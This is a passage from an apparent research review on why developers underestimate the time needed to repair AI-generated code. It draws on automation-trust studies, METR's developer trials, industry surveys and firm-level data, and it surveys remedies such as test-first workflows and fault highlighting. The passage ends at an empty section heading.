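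Feeling productive is a similarly rough guide to how long work takes. Chen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ziegler and colleagues in which Copilot users reported higher productivity, based on how efficient they felt and how well they stayed in flow. A developer can feel efficient and in flow even on a day when her tasks take longer. Companies also often count accepted suggestions, but Chen and colleagues note that these counts don't measure the time spent on a task. A suggestion counts the same whether it works immediately or needs an hour of repair.

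A preference for easier work can explain why developers keep using a tool that saves little time, but not why they get the time wrong when asked about it directly. METR's developers said that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. In the third study by Yu and colleagues, participants who chose AI commonly gave speed as their reason, as did those who chose to work by hand. Some people may answer a question about time by reporting how easy the work felt, which would make the preference and the mistake hard to separate. Either way, developers who plan their week around the answer allow too little time.

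## How does it compare with overconfidence in other kinds of automation?

Pilots, ships' crews and power-plant operators also have to recover when a usually reliable machine fails, and psychologists were studying their mistakes decades before AI could write code. This research explains quite well why people miss a machine's errors and are slow to take over after a failure. It is less useful for explaining why developers underestimate the effort of debugging, because the main experiments measured how well people recovered, not how long they expected recovery to take.

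### Four kinds of overconfidence

"Overconfidence in automation" can mean any of four errors, and people can make one without making the others.

| Error | In a cockpit or control room | In programming |
|---|---|---|
| Overrating the machine's reliability | Believing that an autopilot almost never fails | Expecting one function in five to be faulty when two in five are |
| Checking the machine too little | Not comparing the autopilot's course with a second instrument | Accepting a function without reading or testing it |
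| Overrating one's own assisted work | Feeling sure of a wrong diagnosis that a computer suggested | Believing that a program is secure when it isn't |
| Underrating the cost of recovery | Expecting to regain control in seconds when it takes minutes | Allowing 10 minutes for a repair that takes an hour |

Underestimating repair time is hard to distinguish from overrating the assistant's reliability when the only evidence is a forecast for the whole task. In the earlier invented example, prompting and checking took 15 minutes, 40% of outputs needed repair, and repairs averaged 90 minutes, so the average task took 51 minutes. A developer who expects faults in only 20% of outputs will forecast 15 + 0.2 × 90 = 33 minutes. Another, who knows the true fault rate but plans on the typical 30-minute repair, will forecast 15 + 0.4 × 30 = 27 minutes. Both forecasts are far too short, but only the second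 developer is wrong about how long a repair takes. METR's developers could have made either error, or both.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (relying on it too little). The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty misused an automated navigation system. When the system malfunctioned, nobody intervened, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground.

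Disuse often starts with false alarms, which are common when designers don't allow for how rare the danger is. Suppose an alarm catches every dangerous hour but also goes off in 1% of safe ones. If one hour in 1,000 is dangerous, operators will hear about ten false alarms for each real one, and they may start to ignore them all. Similarly, after several bad suggestions, a developer may delete a generated function that needed only a two-minute fix. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) describes both misuse and disuse as common, so people can trust machines too little as well as too much.

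Psychologists usually divide misuse of automation into complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little, and automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, concludes that complacency arises when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone doesn't remove it. A developer who answers messages while an assistant writes code works under much the same conditions.

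Automation bias leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the machine has not pointed out, both of which are failures of verification. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* gives a coding example of each: a reviewer may accept a duplicated routine or fail to notice a missing test.

As a remedy, automation researchers usually recommend calibrated trust, which means trusting a machine as much as its reliability warrants. Trust that is accurate on average can still be wrong for particular tasks. Suppose an assistant gets 90% of small scripts right but only 50% of changes to an old payment system, and a developer who does equal amounts of both expects it to be right 70% of the time. She will check the scripts too carefully and the payment code not carefully enough.

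Trust also changes with experience. In three experiments that Dzindolet and others published in 2003, students used an automated aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable versions. Explaining why the aid might make mistakes restored their trust, even when that trust was unwarranted.

The students' high initial trust fits Yu and colleagues' finding that people expected AI to save them far more time than an intelligent human helper would. The effect of the explanations may also apply to coding. A developer who blames a bad repair on a vague prompt may keep trusting the assistant as much as before.

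### Confidence in work done with AI

Two well-known experiments tested whether people accurately judge work they did with AI help. Both are often cited as evidence that AI makes people overconfident, but neither measured repair time.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five short programming tasks in which it was easy to make a security mistake. About two-thirds, chosen at random, had an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, and everyone could search the web. The table shows the share of answers with no security mistakes.

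| Task | With assistant (33 people) | Without assistant (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message so that others can verify who sent it | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number as text, in the language C | 21% | 14% |

People with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks, although some of the remaining answers did not run, so they were neither secure nor insecure. On the database task, the assistant often pasted the user's input directly into the command, which lets an attacker insert their own commands.

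The evidence is less conclusive than the paper's abstract suggests. Across all five tasks, participants with the assistant had roughly half the odds of giving a secure answer, after adjustment for experience, student status and security training. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 72% lower odds to 2% higher (p = 0.056), and no single task showed a significant effect after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. According to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues found only 10% more security bugs with AI. That experiment used C, and the C task was the only one on which Perry and colleagues' participants did no worse with the assistant.

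Participants with the assistant were also more confident in their answers. On every task, they rated their code as more secure, on average, than the other group rated theirs. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, assistant users rated their code's security at 3.5 on average, compared with 2.0 for the others. One participant who wasn't sure of a detail said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now."

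People who wrote secure code tended to trust the assistant less. On the file-access task, their average trust rating was 1.5, compared with 4.0 among people whose answers were insecure. Only four of the 33 people wrote a secure answer, and they may have trusted the assistant less because they already knew enough about security to spot its mistakes.

These participants overrated their finished work, but they had not noticed the faults and so had no repairs to estimate.

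The second experiment shows why a comparison group matters. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave people 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. One group had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) on every problem, and the other worked alone. Afterwards, participants estimated how many they had got right, with the promise of a bonus for accuracy.

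| | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Alone (207 people) | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |
| Difference | 3.60 | 3.51 | |

People who used ChatGPT and people who worked alone both thought they had done much better than they had, and by almost the same amount. Aalto University nevertheless announced the study under the headline *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. ChatGPT also didn't affect how well people could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, they would have been more confident in the right one about 62% of the time with ChatGPT and 61% without it, compared with 50% by chance.

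An earlier experiment in the same paper also suggests that people overrate AI. Before solving a set of problems with ChatGPT, 246 people expected it to raise their scores by an average of 4.3 points, from 11.64 to 15.96. Afterwards, they thought it had added 4.9. They actually averaged 12.98, and 3,543 people who had done the same problems without AI in an older study averaged 9.45, which suggests a real gain of about 3.5 points.

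The older sample may have differed in other ways, so the real gain is uncertain. Across the two experiments, people who had worked alone thought they had solved 13.6 problems, while ChatGPT users thought they would have solved only 11.6 alone. ChatGPT users may have overrated its help partly by underestimating what they could do without it. METR's developers could have made a similar mistake when they looked back, since they also had to imagine doing the same tasks by hand.

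In both experiments, people who said they understood AI technology well overestimated their scores slightly more than others did, but the correlations were only about 0.2, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* suggests that junior programmers are most at risk, because people with little skill tend to overrate themselves the most. Fernandes and colleagues also found that pattern, but it was weaker among people using ChatGPT.

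Overconfidence also depends on the task. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment in which 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test. On average they scored higher than they had predicted. The gap was 0.93 questions for people who had not used AI and 0.53 for those who had used it without extra feedback or incentives. The differences between the study's five groups were not statistically significant.

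None of these estimates concerned time. Sessions in the second experiment by Fernandes and colleagues took about 52 minutes with ChatGPT and 25 without, although the ChatGPT group also had an extra questionnaire. The questions covered only scores, ability and difficulty, so nobody knows whether participants noticed how much longer they were taking.

### Taking over after a failure

Repairing generated code most closely resembles suddenly taking over a job that a machine has been doing. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves operators with the parts of the job that designers could not automate, while depriving them of the practice they need to do those parts well. Endsley and Kiris found in 1995 that when a computer system advising people on a navigation task failed, those who had left the decisions to it were slower to decide what to do and knew less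 about their situation. A developer repairing generated code is in a similar position because she did not follow the steps that produced it.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a meta-analysis that three of them published in 2014. It covered 18 experiments, each comparing different degrees of automation (DOA), meaning how much of a task the machine did. More automation reduced people's workload and improved performance while the machine worked. But when the machine failed, people who had been using more automation did worse. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

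The meta-analysis measured these relationships with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1. The average correlation between the degree of automation and performance was +0.51 while the machine worked and −0.34 when people had to take over. The second figure comes from only nine experiments. It is statistically significant (p = 0.03) in a one-sided test, which tests for harm but not for benefit. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.06.

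The harm seemed greatest when the machine chose what to do as well as gathering and analyzing information. In experiments that compared automation with and without that ability to choose, the correlations were +0.68 while the machine worked and −0.90 after it failed, but they come from six experiments at most.

A coding assistant that explains an error message leaves the developer to choose a fix, while one that rewrites the function chooses it for her. If the lumberjack effect holds for programming, she should find it harder to take over from the assistant that rewrites the function. Shen and Tamkin's results are consistent with this, since the developers who asked only about concepts scored much better on the quiz than those who kept asking the assistant to fix their code.

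Most participants in the 18 experiments were students working on simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested whether the lumberjack effect holds for professionals. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures or reduce their workload. It improved their awareness of the situation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning had previously argued that simple and complex technological systems differ in kind, so results from one may not apply to the other.

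Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect, mainly because the automation had kept working. The automation was a computer system that guided crews through test procedures, and the failure was in a valve in the plant. Good guidance might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. A proper test would have the guidance system break down or recommend a wrong step.

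They had other objections too. The experiment didn't measure performance when everything was working, so it could not show a trade-off. The awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew their current values. With eight crews per condition, the experiment could have missed a real difference. When asked directly, the operators did report feeling more out of touch with the process at higher degrees of automation.

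The argument about the valve is convincing. A developer who uses a reliable assistant to find a fault in an old program is in much the same position as the nuclear crews, and more automation may well help her. But the lumberjack effect concerns faults that come from the assistant itself, which the crews never faced, so the nuclear experiment is weak evidence that generated code is easy to repair. Jamieson and Skraaning are right, though, that experiments on students are a poor guide to experts, and Wickens and colleagues agree that the question is still open for complex work. The 18 experiments are a reason to expect slower repairs, but they can't be used to predict how much slower an experienced developer would be.

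### Where the comparison breaks down

Automation bias affects people who think the machine is right, but the three Copilot users whose repairs failed in 2022 knew its code was wrong. If they were too trusting, finding the fault should have made them more wary, as it did for the students looking for soldiers. Trust could still play a smaller part, because a developer who knows that one line is wrong may still assume that the rest of the code is sound and expect a short repair.

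Distrust doesn't prevent the error either. The Stack Overflow and JetBrains surveys suggest that many developers are cautious about AI but use it constantly. Using an unreliable tool isn't necessarily misuse, since it can be sensible for someone who checks everything.

A wary developer can still forecast badly. In the invented example, suppose she expects faults in 60% of outputs, rather than the true 40%, and allows 30 minutes for each repair. She will forecast 15 + 0.6 × 30 = 33 minutes, although the average task takes 51. She trusts the assistant less than she should, yet she still underestimates the time. Warning her that AI makes mistakes would not help, because she already expects more mistakes than it makes.

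The biggest difference is that a programmer can usually throw the machine's work away. A pilot whose autopilot fails has to fly the plane immediately, so the outcome depends on how well the pilot performs in the time available. A programmer can usually take as long as the code needs, so a bad recovery means extra hours of work, which she can limit by rewriting the code. She therefore has to decide whether to repair the machine's code or write her own, a choice the pilot doesn't face.

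*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) examines how people choose between automated and manual ways of doing a job, and identifies two mistakes that also apply to debugging. Some people don't recognize that they have a choice, while others know they have one but misjudge how much they would gain from each option. P20, the Copilot user who stuck with a regular expression, seems to have made the first mistake, but only the second can involve underestimating the effort of a repair.

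## Does the error persist with the coding agents of 2026?

No study appears to have tested this directly. In a May 2026 survey report, METR said its own early-2025 trial was the only study it knew of that had compared people's estimates of AI's effect with measured results for the same people. Newer studies have measured how fast developers work with agents, how fast they think they work, and how much checking is left to reviewers. They make it likely that many developers still overestimate how much AI helps them, but they can't show whether developers still underestimate how long repairs take.

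### Which faults are left for people

Agents fix some of their own mistakes, so more of a developer's effort now goes into describing the task, reviewing the result and deciding when to step in. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers supervise agents, points out that people who used to check one suggestion at a time may have to follow changes across many files and answer the agent's requests for approval.

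Fewer faults reach the developer, but that alone does not improve her forecasts. In the earlier invented example, 40% of outputs had a fault. Three-quarters of the repairs took 30 minutes each, and the rest took 270. Suppose an agent now makes three-quarters of the repairs by itself. It could make the same share of the quick and slow repairs, or make all the quick ones and leave all the slow ones. The table assumes that prompting, waiting and checking still take 15 minutes, and that the developer still allows 30 minutes for each repair.

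| What the agent fixes | Outputs still faulty | Mean repair | Forecast per task | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 90 min | 27 min | 51 min |
| Three-quarters of each kind | 10% | 90 min | 18 min | 24 min |
| Only the short repairs | 10% | 270 min | 18 min | 42 min |

The agent saves time in both lower rows. But if it leaves only the long repairs, the developer's forecast is still 24 minutes too low, the same as when the agent fixed nothing. Nine tasks in ten would need no repair, so she would have little reason to include repair time in her forecast.

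Nobody has measured which row is closer to real work. The last row is plausible because an agent can work from a failed test, while a fault that no test catches, such as a misread requirement, reaches the developer with no error message to start from. But she can ask the agent to help find the fault, which may shorten even the long repairs.

### METR's second experiment

METR (2026) started a new experiment in August 2025 with 57 experienced open-source developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR again chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. By then many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

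| Developers | Change in completion time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new results are consistent with AI having made no difference. Still, if both ranges are 95% intervals and the two estimates are independent, chance would produce a change as large as the one from +19% to −18% only about one time in 40. But the second figure covers only ten of the original 16 developers, the ones who were willing to go back to doing some of their work without AI.

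METR considers the new data very weak evidence about the size of the change, mainly because people who expected a lot from AI stayed out of the study. More developers than before said they would not want to do half of their work without AI. One compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off.

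Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Some were also less likely to finish tasks that METR assigned to the condition without AI, and one finished none of them.

When developers withhold tasks from an experiment, the measured time saving can be much smaller than the real one. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 1,000 minutes to 800, or by 20%. If she withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the experiment includes only seven tasks, and AI cuts their total from 700 minutes to 650, or by about 7%. METR therefore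 thinks its estimates probably understate the time that AI saves.

This reasoning assumes that developers can tell in advance where AI will help. If they were only guessing, the withheld tasks would be much like the others, and leaving them out would not bias the result. Developers in the first trial could tell to some extent, since AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save the most time. METR is probably right about the direction of the bias, but its size depends on how accurate the developers' expectations were, which nobody checked.

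Agents also make working time hard to record, because some developers worked on an unrelated task while the agent was busy. Someone who starts an agent, does something else for half an hour and then spends five minutes on the result could reasonably record either five minutes or 35. METR calls the recorded times unreliable for developers who run several agents at once. Some developers also said that the quality of their finished work differed between conditions, for instance because they wrote more tests or documentation in one of them, so the two times do not always cover equivalent work.

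From its conversations with participants, METR believes that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before.

### Why a speedup would not settle the question

If AI assistance now cuts completion time by 18%, a developer who still expects a 24% cut, the average forecast in METR's first trial, is wrong by only six percentage points. If she has come to expect a 60% cut as the tools have improved, she is wrong by 42 points, about as much as the developers in that trial, even though the assistant still saves her time. Whether developers now overestimate the speedup by less therefore depends on how fast their expectations have risen compared with real savings.

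Expectations seem to have risen. METR thinks developers avoided its second experiment mainly because they expected more from AI. The developer who compared two hours with 20 expected to save 90% of the time on those tasks. That estimate may be right, but the developer kept the tasks out of the experiment, so nobody timed them.

METR's account of the second experiment gives no forecasts to compare with the recorded times, and no figures for time spent on repairs. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* takes its main evidence on coding from METR's first trial and the older Copilot trial by Peng and colleagues. For people who use the agents of 2026, there are still no forecasts or repair times to compare directly.

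Agents misjudge their own running time, so developers can't solve this by asking the agent for a forecast. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three recent agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then had them do the tasks without a time limit. The tasks included programming, office work on a computer and automated research.

| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Median forecast | Median running time | Typical error |
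|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 min | 6 min | 3.8-fold |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 min | 10 min | 2.9-fold |
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 min | 13 min | 2.6-fold |

The agents usually overestimated how long they would take, which is the reverse of the planning fallacy. Even an accurate estimate would cover only the time the developer spends waiting, not the time she then needs to review the code or repair a fault that the agent missed.

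A developer might also ask an agent how long the task would have taken by hand. In a preliminary test, an earlier version of Fable estimated that a skilled professional would take about four times as long as it would, and Sol estimated about three times as long. The fourfold ratio would mean that the agent cuts the time by 75%, but the researchers did not time any professionals to check this.

### What developers believe now

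METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI had tripled their speed. If that means the same tasks take a third of the time, the reduction is 67%, far larger than any METR measured in late 2025. But the survey and the measurements covered different people doing different work, and the measurements probably understate the speedup, so we can't use the gap between them to tell how wrong the respondents were.

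The survey also covered value, because people can get faster without achieving much more. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour that would have taken two days by hand, but that they wouldn't have built without AI. The median respondent said that AI had multiplied the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2, depending on the wording of the question. Looking back, respondents put the figure at 1.3 for March 2025, a month in which METR's first trial recorded a slowdown among its developers.

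METR has some reasons to think the answers are too high. It looked closely at seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on at least two questions. It could see the finished work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. Knowing about the first trial may have made them more realistic, or it may have led them to overcorrect. The sample is also unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email responded.

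In a second study, METR tried to use records instead of people's memories. It collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. METR divided these estimates by the time each person had spent with the agent and got ratios from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

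METR treats these ratios as a loose upper limit on how much AI increased each person's productivity. In a comparison on 34 sessions, the model usually gave longer times than people did. The staff also used the agent for work they would not have done otherwise. Such work made up about 47% of the estimated time by hand in a sample of eight code changes from one person. Several staff members gave METR their own estimates of the speedup, and all were below the calculated figure. That does not show that they underrated the agent, because the calculated figure was probably too high.

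The method counts only some of the time spent on repairs. If the agent fails and the person spends an hour telling it what to fix, METR counts that hour as time with AI and gives no credit for the failed work. But METR measured the person's time by adding up the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. If someone spends 40 minutes reading the agent's code or debugging it by hand without messaging the agent, the total may leave out most of those minutes.

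In a survey of 3,500 developers and managers, the software company Atlassian (2025) found that 68% of developers reported saving more than ten hours a week with AI. A year later, the share reporting savings of at least ten hours had dropped to 26%, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026), a Swiss report on the same survey, gives 25%. It also reports that 87% of developers agreed that AI helps them write and deliver code faster, while 65% reported extra work reviewing AI-generated code.

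The survey does not show that developers have become more realistic. The 2026 edition covered a different and smaller group, of about 1,100 developers and 400 managers. Reviewing may really have used up more of the time saved. Developers may also have started to compare this year's work with last year's, when they already had AI, rather than with work done by hand. Without measured times, nobody can tell whether the 68%, the 26% or neither was close to the truth.

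Increased friction, one of the reasons given for the fall, may also be less common than reported. Inside IT reports that 72% of respondents agreed that there was more friction in their work than before AI, while InfoQ reports that 28% noticed clearly less. These shares add up to exactly 100%, so the 72% probably includes people who had noticed no change.

Other developers still report large savings. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, analyzed a survey of JetBrains employees. Technical staff reported that a coding agent had saved them a median of ten hours in the past week. At least half therefore reported saving ten hours or more, compared with only about a quarter of Atlassian's respondents. People who had used the agent only for coding reported a median of three hours. The higher figures came from people who also used it for tasks such as research, planning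 and data analysis.

Respondents to the same survey also described what had made them lose time. Of 67 usable answers, 49% mentioned wrong or poor-quality output, including one fix that looked plausible but treated only a symptom. Another 21% mentioned prompting and steering the agent, and 18% mentioned verification. Faulty output is therefore still the reason for lost time that agent users mention most often, although these percentages are shares of written answers, not of working time.

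People who complained about poor output still reported a median saving of nine hours, the same as the others. They may have subtracted the time they lost to bad output before answering. They may have used the agent more, and so had both more savings and more bad output. Or they may have remembered the bad output when asked about it directly but left it out when they estimated their savings. Only the last would be the kind of error that Vaithilingam and colleagues described, and the survey can't distinguish between the three.

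Earlier studies support the suspicion that developers' opinions of coding assistants are more positive than measurements. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 papers on coding assistants and sorted the results of those that explicitly studied productivity. Of 90 results about developers' perceptions, 71% were positive and 7% negative, compared with 55% and 14% of 77 objective results. Results about time were almost all positive, but five of eight results about the quality of the assistants themselves were negative, mostly because of inaccurate output.

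The gap between 71% and 55% does not measure anyone's overconfidence, because the perceived and objective results often concern different people and outcomes. Several results can also come from one paper. Some questionnaires gave developers no way to report harm, since disagreeing that an assistant had improved their productivity could mean either that it made no difference or that it made things worse. Wittig and colleagues count only whether a result was positive or negative, so a developer who thinks she saved 60% but saved 5% would show no discrepancy.

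### Where the work went

If developers overlook work that agents create, some of that work should show up in company records. Three large studies from 2026 looked at such records, and two contain signs of repair work.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies between January 2021 and March 2026. They compared the change in output at companies that adopted AI tools with the change over the same period at companies that had not adopted them yet or never did. Coding agents increased the lines of code written by 30% and the number of pull requests by 23%. Finished work, which they measured by the tasks companies marked as resolved, did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

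Reviews were part of the reason. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Those revisions are some evidence of repair work, because a reviewer who sends code back has usually found something the author has to fix. But some of the fixes will have been stylistic, and the records don't include how long they took.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen from an average of 21 a month to 44. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, the researchers estimate that AI multiplied each developer's pull requests by about 1.5.

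Faults did not visibly increase afterwards. The share of changes that undid an earlier change stayed about the same. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same project. AI-written changes also went through no more rounds of revision than others. This is the best evidence so far that agents can greatly increase output without a matching rise in visible failures.

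But the records cover only what happened after a developer submitted the code. A pull request that took three hours of repairs to an agent's work looks the same as one that needed none. Bug fixes per developer also grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for pull requests as a whole, so fixes made up a larger share of the work. He and colleagues can't tell whether developers were repairing new AI-written code or old faults they finally had time for. They identified fixes partly from titles, which AI tools write more uniformly, so some of the increase may only reflect clearer labels.

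The gains also depended on the age of the project. Adopting AI raised pull requests by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. This fits the slowdown METR found in large, mature projects.

The study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang measures only output. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, they found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. If activity is 2.8 times as high and releases 1.3 times, each release has more than twice as much coding activity behind it. Some of the extra activity could be repair, but it could equally be abandoned experiments, bigger releases or finished code waiting for a reviewer. These figures therefore neither support nor weaken the claim that developers underestimate debugging.

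Reviewers took on more work at the company He and colleagues studied. Pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them rose by half, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The company coped mainly by handing reviews to automated tools. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Fewer human comments could also help explain why revisions did not increase there, although they did across the 718 companies Chen and Stratton studied.

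AI-written changes at that company took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size, so a developer who correctly predicts when her code will be ready for review could still misjudge when it will be finished. She may also spend time on other people's generated code without subtracting it from the time her own assistant saves. At JetBrains, 55% of those who answered said they had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week. The question about hours saved did not ask them to subtract that time.

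## What helps developers judge the cost of repair better?

The best-supported way to improve a time estimate is to start from measured times on earlier tasks, but the experiments that show this involved work without AI. Researchers have tested several other remedies on generated code. Some helped people judge the code correctly or finish sooner, but none of the experiments measured whether people's time estimates improved.

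In the earlier invented example, the developer forecast 27 minutes per task and took 51. She was wrong only about the average length of a repair, so her error was:

shortfall = chance of a fault × (mean repair time − repair time she allows)

If a developer gets an average of 0.4 faults per task, and each takes 90 minutes to repair but she allows only 30, she underestimates repair time by an average of 0.4 × (90 − 30) = 24 minutes per task. She can reduce this error by getting fewer faults, shortening the repairs, or allowing more time for them. Only the last improves her judgment, because the first two just reduce the amount of repair work.

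| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence so far | Effect on time estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on tests first | Chance of a fault | More correct judgments, no clear change in speed | Unknown |
| Highlighting likely faults | Time to find a fault | Possibly faster work | Unknown |
| Smaller requests | Chance of a fault and longest repairs | More issues solved, in a small observational study | Unknown |
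| A time limit on repairs | Decision to stop | Worked examples only | Unknown |
| A record of past tasks | The estimate itself | Better predictions in tasks without AI | Positive, but unknown for coding with AI |

### Agreeing on tests before accepting code

Some faults arise because the request was ambiguous. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system that settles such ambiguities before the programmer sees any code. Suppose someone asks for a function that recognizes lowercase words joined by an underscore. TiCoder generates several candidate programs and asks whether "aa_bb_cc" should count. If the programmer says no, it discards every candidate that accepts that text. It first asks about the test that divides the candidates most evenly, so that either answer eliminates many of them.

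In the experiment, 15 programmers, mostly PhD students, did three short Python tasks, each with a different version of the assistant. They had to find the one correct program among five candidates.

| Version | Correct judgments | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 40% | 328 s |
| Programmer approves or rejects two tests | 84% | 284 s |
| Programmer supplies the results of two tests | 64% | 254 s |

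Only the rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant. Part of that rise occurred because correct answers to the tests left people with three or four candidate programs to choose from instead of five. Wrong answers removed the correct program, and on one edge case, half of the people who had to supply the result got it wrong.

Confidence changed much less than accuracy. Participants rated their confidence at 13.5 out of 20 without tests and 15.9 when they approved or rejected tests. They could not edit the code, so the experiment included no repairs.

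*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents. Its tool, Aporia, asks yes-or-no questions about a planned feature, such as whether authors may see who reviewed their paper. It lists the answers and turns each one into a set of tests. Fourteen programmers used Aporia for one 25-minute task and Claude Code for another, with both running the same model. They then described from memory what their program did. With Aporia, 4.7% of their statements contradicted the code, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, when those users could open the papers.

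The questions may have helped more than the tests. Participants rated the list of decisions at 4.4 out of 5 and the tests at 3.3. With Claude Code, seven people began to voice doubts about their design only when they had to describe it. Before estimating a repair, a developer could quickly check whether she can say what the code does and, if she can't, allow time to find out.

Other systems have the agent write tests without asking anyone. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that writes tests before the code and then revises both. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) reports that test-first methods raised the accuracy of generated web applications by 15.5 to 23.7 percentage points when the model was capable enough or the feedback reliable. But if an agent misreads a request, its tests may contain the same mistake, and the wrong code will then pass them.

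### Pointing to the likely fault

Highlighting parts of the code can shorten the search for a fault. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested two kinds of highlighting with 30 employees of a large technology company, who had up to ten minutes to correct each of three faulty programs. One kind marked the words and symbols to which the model had assigned the lowest probability when generating the code. The other marked those that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed when correcting the same program.

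| Highlighting | Average time | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 min | 38% |
| Least likely code | 9.6 min | 30% |
| Code that others had changed | 8.6 min | 50% |

Participants were significantly faster when highlights marked what others had changed than when they marked unlikely code, but the advantage over no highlighting could be due to chance (p = 0.066). The time limit probably made this advantage look smaller, because 70% of participants without highlights ran out of time, compared with 44% of those who saw what others had changed. The differences in tests passed were not significant.

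Marking the code that other programmers changed is more useful than marking code to which the model assigned a low probability. Low-probability code is often good because there can be many reasonable options, such as different names for a variable, which makes each one improbable. But in the experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, somebody had to repair the same program before the changes could be marked. They suggest that companies could instead use records of how programmers edit generated code to train a system that marks code likely to be changed.

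Participants also saw a design with a single confidence score for the whole program. Most disliked it because it didn't help them find the error, and one said that 80% and 90% felt much the same. A reliable score would still be valuable for forecasting repair time, because it would give the chance of a fault. A drop from 90% to 80% would raise that chance from 10% to 20%, doubling the time to set aside for repairs.

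*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool at Meta that picks out the parts of an AI-written change most in need of human attention. On 208 changes with a known problem, at least one of the tool's top five picks matched a real fault 9.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for Meta's older AI reviewer. It was also six times faster. But in nine out of ten faulty changes it still flagged the wrong places or none, so having such a tool isn't enough reason to expect a short search.

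### Asking for less at a time

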